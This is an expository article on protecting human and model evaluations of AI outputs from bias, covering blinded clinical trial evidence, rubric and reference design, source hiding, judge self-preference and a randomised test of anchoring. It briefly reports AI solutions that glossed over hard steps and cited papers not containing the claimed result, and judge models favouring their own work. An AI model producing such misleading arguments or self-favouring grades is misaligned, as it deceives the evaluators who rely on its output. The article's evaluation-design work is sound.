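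When Sossavi and colleagues revealed the first reader's identity, second readers corrected 19.1% of errors, up from 13.6%. That seems to conflict with the grading experiment in which teachers deferred more to a harsh grade labelled as an AI's. But Sossavi's team had told its readers how accurate the AI was and where it commonly failed. A label probably makes evaluators more or less critical depending on what they already believe about the source. Hiding it removes useful suspicion as well as deference, so evaluators who don't know the source need another reason to check carefully.

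### Clinical trials that assessed outcomes twice

In a clinical trial, an assessor decides whether a wound has healed or how severe a patient's symptoms are. If the assessor knows who received the new treatment, their hopes for it may influence the decision. The assessor has to see the patient, just as an evaluator has to see the model's answer, but doesn't need to know which treatment the patient had.

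In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) looked for trials in which both a blinded and an unblinded assessor had judged the same outcome. Related reviews covered outcomes measured on a scale and the time until an event. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* brings together the three estimates. A ratio below 1 or a difference below 0 means that unblinded assessors saw more benefit from the treatment than blinded assessors did.

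| Type of outcome | Comparison of unblinded with blinded assessors | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Ratio of odds ratios | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Score on a scale | Difference in effect, in standard deviations | −0.23 | −0.40 to −0.06 |
| Time until an event | Ratio of hazard ratios | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.93 |

Suppose 50% of patients on the old treatment fail to recover, and a blinded assessor finds that 44% of patients on the new one fail to recover. The odds ratio is about 0.8. Multiplying it by 0.64 gives 0.51, so an unblinded assessor would report that 34% of patients on the new treatment failed to recover. The apparent improvement would be 16 percentage points instead of 6.

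This design is strong because both assessors judge the same patients. If one assessor is stricter overall, that strictness affects both treatment groups and largely cancels out of the comparison, leaving any tendency to judge the two groups differently. In model evaluation, the corresponding bias is favouring one system over another, and a project could measure it by having blinded and unblinded raters score the same answers.

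### Why other reviews find smaller effects

Most trials use only one kind of assessor, so researchers usually compare trials that blinded their assessors with trials that didn't. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* combined four studies of this kind and found a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01 (95% interval 0.90 to 1.13), or no average exaggeration. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials*, which covered 408 trials of dental and oral treatments, found an exaggeration of 0.06 standard deviations (interval −0.06 to 0.18).

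*Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews*, an analysis of 2,443 trials, found that a lack of blinding was associated with treatment effects being exaggerated by about 10% on average. Blinding can also mean hiding the treatment from patients and doctors, so this figure is not specific to assessors.

The analysis of 2,443 trials found little evidence that the average bias depended on the type of outcome. This counts against one explanation for the gap, which is that these comparisons mix subjective outcomes with objective ones such as death, where an assessor has little room for interpretation. The explanation does fit the size of the gap. If unblinded assessors multiplied the odds ratio by 0.64 in a quarter of trials and had no effect in the rest, the average ratio would be 0.64 to the power of 0.25, or about 0.89. That is an 11% reduction,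 close to the 10% figure.

Comparisons between trials have a further weakness, because trials that blind their assessors may differ from those that don't in other ways, such as the patients they enrol or the size of the treatment's real effect. These differences could hide a bias or create the appearance of one. Researchers may pay for two sets of assessors when they expect bias, so the paired trials may show more of it than usual.

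For yes-or-no outcomes, *The impact of blinding on trial results* (2023) found low-certainty evidence of exaggeration when it compared different trials, and moderate-certainty evidence when it compared assessors within the same trial. The within-trial evidence deserves more weight in deciding whether knowing the treatment can change an assessor's judgment. The comparisons between trials are a reason not to assume that this knowledge changes every trial's result by a third.

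The average may also hide biases in both directions. In the analysis of 2,443 trials, results varied more when trials lacked blinding and had subjective outcomes. An enthusiastic rater may favour a new model and a sceptical one may mark it down, so a project can't correct unblinded ratings by subtracting a standard amount.

Hiding the source is often easy, yet researchers frequently don't do it. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* documents this in trials that were not fully blinded, even though earlier reviews had found that unblinded assessors exaggerated treatment effects by between 27% and 68%, depending on the type of outcome. A model evaluator is somewhat harder to protect than a trial assessor, because a model's writing style may reveal its identity, and hiding its name doesn't stop a wrong but convincing argument from changing the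 evaluator's mind.

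## Designs that protect a model evaluation and measure what remains

Nobody can grade a business plan or a proof without reading it, whereas a fingerprint examiner can describe a mark from a crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. For open-ended tasks, the reference answer and the rubric (the list of scoring criteria) are the only parts of an evaluation that people can produce without seeing the model's answer. A project can still reduce other influences on the rating and keep records to estimate how much the model's answer influenced the evaluators' judgments.

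### Seven steps in order

| Step | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the rubric before anyone sees an output | Changing the criteria to suit the model's answer | The rubric may leave out a valid approach |
| Have an answer-blind person write the reference, and an expert check it | The model's errors and preferences entering the reference | The reference may be wrong anyway |
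| Have evaluators lock an initial answer, with reasons and confidence | Misremembering what they thought before exposure | They may cling to a wrong answer or abandon a right one |
| Collect all initial answers before revealing any output | Learning the model's habits from earlier items | Evaluators may know those habits from using the model elsewhere |
| Mix in human answers and hide every source | Favouring or penalising an answer because of who wrote it | The style may reveal the source |
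| Have someone other than the reference's author judge the match | Authors defending their own solutions | A persuasive wrong argument may convince the judge |
| Log revisions separately | Revised answers silently replacing initial ones | The log doesn't show which changes were justified |

In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) followed much of this order to check the automatic grading of a benchmark built from business school cases. Three trained annotators each read the case and the instructor's solution and wrote their own rubric. They then saw a model's answer for the first time and graded it. They saw the automatic rubric and the score from a judge model only after grading.

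On ten answers that all three annotators graded, the human and automatic scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 and were within ten percentage points of each other 40% of the time. After seeing the automatic grading, the annotators called it acceptable or mainly acceptable in 96% of their judgments. These results are compatible, because an annotator can accept a score that differs from their own, and the annotators came within ten points of one another only 46.7% of the time. But if Patel and colleagues had asked only for a verdict after exposure, they would have had no independent scores to compare with the 96%. Those scores also showed that the judge model was 6.4 points more lenient on average.

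A rubric written in advance can be too narrow. OpenAI says some coding benchmark tests are too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. If an output reveals a good approach that the rubric missed, the project should amend the rubric, record the change and rescore every system's answers. The project can catch some problems earlier by trying the rubric on practice answers from a system outside the evaluation.

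Practice answers can also expose vague boundaries between grades. In the second First Proof round, some referees asked the editors how to tell the grades apart. For answers with a mathematical error, the editors' test was whether the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction.

Abouzaid and colleagues also had an expert referee check each human solution, and contributors revised some of the solutions. But the contributors had tried their own problems on several models in April to screen out easy ones, so anyone who revised a solution after that had already seen a model's attempts. A project can avoid this by having somebody else run the trials and report only whether the problem is hard enough.

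Collecting all the initial answers in one batch is easy when the tasks are short. In *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis*, an experiment on guessing people's ages from photographs, participants gave all their initial estimates before the researchers mentioned that they would see other estimates. Withholding this information may also prevent careless first guesses, because participants don't expect help. When tasks are long, evaluators may forget their reasoning before they see the model's outputs, so their notes need to be detailed enough to remind them of it.

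### Hiding the source

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) shows the value of including human work in a model evaluation. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written ones without knowing which were which. The projects had already accepted all 47 human changes, but the maintainers would have accepted only 68% of them. Without that comparison, METR might have blamed the models for rejections that came from strict or inconsistent reviewing.

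METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. As an estimate of how many of the model's changes are good, this assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. Suppose instead that they accept 68% of good changes and 10% of bad ones. The share of good changes, *p*, then satisfies

0.68p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.34

which gives a *p* of about 41%. A project can estimate the rate for bad changes by planting some with known faults among the others.

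The blinding had two weaknesses. METR acknowledges that maintainers may have recognised human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. METR also told maintainers that the changes had passed an automated grader, to make up for the tests they normally have. This was useful information, but it also showed them another assessment of the changes, which may have made them less likely to look for functional faults.

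Removing names doesn't remove style. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests that scientists had sent to an AI agent, had three models judge the work of nine. It removed the names of models and companies, and withheld the cost per token because that can identify a company. Two of the judges were also contestants. For each of them, the researchers calculated

self-preference = (own score for itself − own average score for others) − (other judges' score for it − other judges' average score for others)

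The subtraction accounts for judges that are strict with everyone and contestants that are actually better. Grok 4.5's self-preference was 0.11 points on a ten-point scale, and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 0.83. GPT-5.6 Sol led the ranking by only 0.42 points, and the other two judges both placed Claude Opus 5 ahead of it. The calculation can't distinguish a model that recognises its own style from one that prefers the qualities its work has. In either case, a project should avoid using contestants as judges.

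Preferences in existing data can also depend on which model wrote the text. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined which of two AI-written descriptions of emotions won a comparison. Always picking the generator that had usually won in the training data matched the label in 66% of pairs, which could partly reflect real differences in quality. On pairs where this rule failed, trained judge models still made the same choice as the rule 63% to 80% of the time, so they did far worse than guessing.

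Rewriting every answer in a uniform style might help hide who wrote it, but content can identify an author too. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), a model kept the true author of a research abstract among its candidates in 84.1% of cases when the other candidates worked in unrelated fields. It seemed to rely mainly on the choice and framing of the problem. An AI system with a favourite method of proof could likewise be recognised by that method.

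A project can measure how much labels matter before putting much effort into hiding them. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared how people and models chose between passages by the writer Raymond Queneau and GPT-4's versions when the labels were true and when they were swapped. The passages were the same in both conditions, so a difference in how often people or models chose the human version must come from the labels or from chance.

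The people who run the systems can also be kept from knowing which system is which. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the testers in the second First Proof round knew the systems only as A, B, C and D. This makes it harder to give a favoured system extra help.

### Arguments that are wrong but persuasive

None of this protects an evaluator from a convincing mistake. The First Proof referees repeatedly found that AI solutions covered routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones. Some solutions appealed to "standard arguments" without giving them, or cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that in the first round, which had no formal grading, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check.

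The initial answer can help here if evaluators also write down where they expect a wrong solution to fail. They can then check that step in the model's answer before the fluent parts impress them. Mohammed Abouzaid found the gap in the geometry solutions in much this way. The project can also send only the difficult step to another expert, who can judge it without reading the rest.

A correct solution may avoid the expected difficulty. One system solved a problem on stochastic differential equations differently from the human solution, and its approach impressed the referees. Evaluators should therefore use their list of likely failures to decide where to look, but should not reject a solution just because a listed step is missing.

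### Three arrangements for open-ended tasks

Projects can divide the work in several ways. Suppose an expert needs two hours to solve a task, half an hour to understand it without solving it, and an hour to judge an output. An hour for judging is realistic, since comparisons took over an hour each on average in *GDPval* (2025), where experts ranked unlabelled human and AI work from their own occupations.

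| | One evaluator in stages | Split roles | Panel with and without exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does what | The same person solves the task and then judges the output | One person writes the reference and another judges the output | Three people solve the task without seeing the output, and three others judge it |
| Expert hours per output | 3 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| Main source of error | One person's mistakes | Mistakes in the reference or by the judge | Mistakes that most of the panel share |
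| Remaining bias | Attachment to one's own answer, or movement towards the model's | Too much trust in the reference, or in the model's argument | The output still influences the exposed members, but the project can estimate by how much |

A single evaluator is the cheapest and leaves a record of each change of mind. But one person's verdict can be quite unreliable. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer, and two experts had the same accuracy *q* and independent errors, then

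q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71

so each would be right about 82% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. If the experts tend to make the same mistakes, the gain is smaller.

Separating the solver from the judge removes the judge's attachment to a solution. *SimuVerity* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build engineering simulations, used this principle to check its automatic evaluator. Two experts who hadn't helped design the evaluator rated 30 simulations without seeing its scores or discussing their ratings. The evaluator's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the experts' average. The correlation was still 0.88 without the simulations that the evaluator had scored zero, so easy failures don't explain the result. Because the evaluator's scores couldn't have influenced the experts, this agreement is evidence that the evaluator works.

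Two evaluators who can't see each other's labels still aren't independent if they both see the same model verdict. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of difficult software engineering tasks, a second engineer labelled work on five tasks without seeing the first engineer's labels. But whenever the model graders all agreed, both engineers could see that verdict before settling on their own. The engineers agreed with each other on 85% of individual criteria, and each model grader agreed with the first engineer on 85% to 86%. Seeing the same verdict may have raised both figures, so their similarity doesn't establish that a model grader is as good as a second engineer. Hiding the unanimous verdicts on a random sample of criteria would give a fairer comparison.

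The panel's unexposed members can't rate an output they haven't read, but they can answer questions on which the rating depends, such as how large a market is or whether a proof needs a separate case for negative numbers. The exposed members answer the same questions after reading the output. If 80% of them and 40% of the unexposed members think the separate case is unnecessary, the output has changed people's minds, and an expert can check whether it gave a good reason. Some questions should be unrelated to the output, so that the set doesn't reveal the model's approach.

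A panel also needs members with different standards and weaknesses. In 335 K-Bench cases, two judges passed a piece of work and one rejected it, and GPT-5.6 Sol cast the rejection in 311 of them. The majority verdict in those cases mostly reflected the standard the other two judges shared, which could be right or wrong.

For most projects, it is probably best to split the roles for every task and use the larger panel only on a random sample. Splitting costs little more than using one evaluator, and the project can reuse the reference for every system it tests. From the sample, the project can estimate how strongly the outputs influence judgments, at a fraction of the cost of using the panel on every task.

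### A randomised test of influence

A project can measure that influence directly by having all its evaluators lock an initial answer and then randomly assigning each to one of three groups. One group sees the model's answer, another sees a plausible altered answer, and evaluators in the control group each see only their own initial answer again. Everyone then gives a final answer.

When the answers are numbers, the strength of the influence, or pull, is:

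pull = (mean final estimate after the model's answer − mean final estimate after the altered answer) / (model's answer − altered answer)

Suppose the model estimates that 70% of a company's customers will renew their contracts, and the altered answer is 30%. Evaluators who see 70% finish with an average estimate of 46%, and those who see 30% finish with an average of 40%. The pull is (46 − 40) / (70 − 30) = 0.15, which means that evaluators' final estimates rise by an average of 0.15 percentage points for each extra point in the answer they see.

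If everybody moves the same share of the way towards the answer they see, the pull equals the weight of advice. Unlike individual weights, it stays stable when an evaluator's initial answer is close to the model's. Ordinary inconsistency probably inflated the estimate in the pathology study, but it doesn't inflate the pull, because answers change at random in both groups.

The control group shows how people's answers change when they reconsider without seeing a model's answer. If its final average is 42, the pull of the higher answer is (46 − 42) / (70 − 42) = 0.14, and the pull of the lower answer is (40 − 42) / (30 − 42) = 0.17. A large difference between these figures would suggest that evaluators find one answer more believable or are more willing to revise in one direction.

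A project shouldn't use the reference answer in place of a control group. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers’ Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* had no usable control estimates and substituted an official figure for how common the diseases are. If unexposed people would have guessed something different from that figure, the calculation mixes participants' ignorance with the effect of the number they saw.

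*Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995) introduced an anchoring index that uses the same ratio, with medians instead of means, and researchers have used it since. Jacowitz and Kahneman first collected estimates from people who had seen no anchor, then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. An evaluation project can use the same percentiles of its locked initial answers to choose plausible altered answers. With model judges, it can easily repeat the test in fresh contexts. Huang and colleagues queried each model 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one, and counted anchoring as clear when the difference was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4.

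A single figure for the pull of a model's answer won't fit every distance between that answer and the evaluator's own. In *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, people gave an initial estimate and then saw an anchor above or below it. They moved further toward more distant anchors, but the movement levelled off when the anchor was between 60% and 80% away. *Fooling with facts* (2019) found a similar limit across 42 questions. If evaluators move 30 points whether the model's answer is 60 or 80 points away, the ratio of movement to distance is 0.5 in the first case and about 0.38 in the second. A project should therefore test distances like those between its evaluators' answers and the model's.

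When answers aren't numbers, the project can compare the percentage of evaluators who accept a claim after reading different solutions. If 50% accept it after reading a solution that asserts it, and 20% accept it after reading an altered version that denies it, the solution's position has shifted acceptance by 30 percentage points. The altered version needs to be about as long and as well written as the original, or the comparison will also measure the effects of length and writing quality.

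### Separating learning from anchoring

A pull of 0.15 may be a reasonable response to the answer rather than contamination. The altered answer is worthless as evidence, but the evaluators don't know that. Evaluators in both groups believe the answer they see might be informative, and a sensible person who is unsure gives some weight to a competent source. The benchmark for two equally good judges is 0.5, so a pull of 0.15 might even be too small.

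Evaluators should give no weight to a number they know is random. The project can add two groups and truthfully tell them that a coin toss decided whether they would see 30 or 70. Suppose these groups finish with averages of 41 and 43. Their pull is 2/40 = 0.05, and all of it is contamination if they believed the explanation. The other 0.10 in the original comparison comes from evaluators treating the model's answer as information, which may be partly justified and partly excessive trust in the model.

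The division is only approximate. People who believe a number came from a good model may search harder for reasons it could be right, which would also strengthen the anchoring. A random number also comes without an argument, so it can't be used to measure how far fluent reasoning misleads people. In the judge-advisor experiments, people moved towards advice they knew to be useless, but some studies of what people would pay for goods have found almost no effect from numbers that were obviously random. If a project finds that random answers don't sway its evaluators, it still needs to test persuasive wrong ones.

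To examine the remaining 0.10, the project can use questions whose answers it has verified and compare how far evaluators move towards the model's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. Evaluators who check the model's reasoning should move much further towards right answers. If evaluators move equally far in both cases, they are mostly trusting the source. Collins notes that adjusting from a nearby value can be an efficient way to estimate when thinking takes effort. That may justify the habit in everyday decisions, but a project pays its evaluators to think the question through.

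### How many evaluators the test needs

Suppose evaluators' final estimates for an item have a standard deviation of 15 points, and a project wants an 80% chance of detecting the six-point difference in the example at the usual 5% significance level. The number of judgments it needs in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 6² = 98

This assumes that the judgments are independent. If each evaluator judges 20 items in the same group, they aren't, because some people are consistently more generous or easier to sway. Suppose differences between evaluators account for a tenth of the variation, an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The project then has to multiply the number of judgments by

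1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

The design needs about 284 judgments from each of its three groups, which takes 15 evaluators per group, or 45 in total. Even with 45 evaluators, the 95% interval around a pull of 0.15 would run from about 0.05 to 0.25.

The coin-toss comparison requires nine times as many judgments, because a pull of 0.05 produces a difference of only two points, a third as large. That means 128 evaluators in each of the two groups. Few projects can recruit that many experts, though a study with less specialised evaluators might.

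Adjusting for the locked initial answers can reduce these numbers. If initial and final estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the adjustment removes 64% of the variance. The coin-toss test would then need about 46 evaluators per group, provided the clustering stayed the same. The main comparison would need only six, but with so few people one unusual evaluator could change the result, so a project should recruit more.

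Showing answers that are further apart also makes the estimate more precise, up to a point. *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) uses anchors to shift people's beliefs and studies the consequences. The variance of its estimate falls with the square of the difference between the groups' average beliefs. In a study of household donations, replacing anchors of 120 and 12,000 shekels with 10 and 40,000 could have roughly halved the variance. But evaluators may dismiss an extreme answer, and a project mainly needs to know how they respond to believable ones.

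Results can depend on which items are judged as well as who judges them. K-Bench collected 4,806 assessments but covered only 178 tasks, so it calculated confidence intervals by resampling tasks. If 45 evaluators all judge the same 20 items, the results are weak evidence of how they would respond to very different ones. Giving evaluators different sets of items would make the estimate apply more widely.

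A project can also vary the condition from item to item, so that each evaluator sees the model's answer on some items, an altered answer on others, and only their own on the rest. Each person's general leniency then largely cancels out, so the project needs fewer evaluators. But someone who notices one altered answer may become suspicious of all the others, and what they learn from one item can affect how they judge the next.

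### The ethics of showing altered answers

Researchers sometimes withhold information to avoid influencing people. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three student annotators knew that their work would appear in a research paper but not what the paper was about. Other studies deceive participants. *Probing the Hypersalience Hypothesis* told participants that the estimates they saw came from people in an earlier study, but the researchers had chosen those estimates in advance. Presenting an altered answer as the model's own is also deception, so an ethics board should review any project that does this.

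Evaluators can agree beforehand to a study where some answers contain deliberate changes, without knowing which. This is more honest, but the warning may make them more careful than usual and so reduce the influence of the model's answer. A project that routinely plants errors can solve this by giving the same warning in its ordinary evaluations, where extra care is welcome.

Afterwards, the project should tell evaluators which answers it altered and correct any false information. This matters most in fields such as medicine, where a doctor might remember a false claim and act on it. The project must also keep the altered answers, and any judgments people made after seeing them, out of the reference answers and training data. The grant competition took a similar precaution by choosing its winners from the initial scores.

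A project may not need to alter the model's answers. A model often gives different answers when asked the same question several times, so a project can randomly show evaluators one of two real answers and describe both truthfully. The pull formula works in the same way. The two answers may be too close together for the project to measure a small effect, but the evaluators see only genuine output, including the kinds of mistake they will meet in ordinary work.
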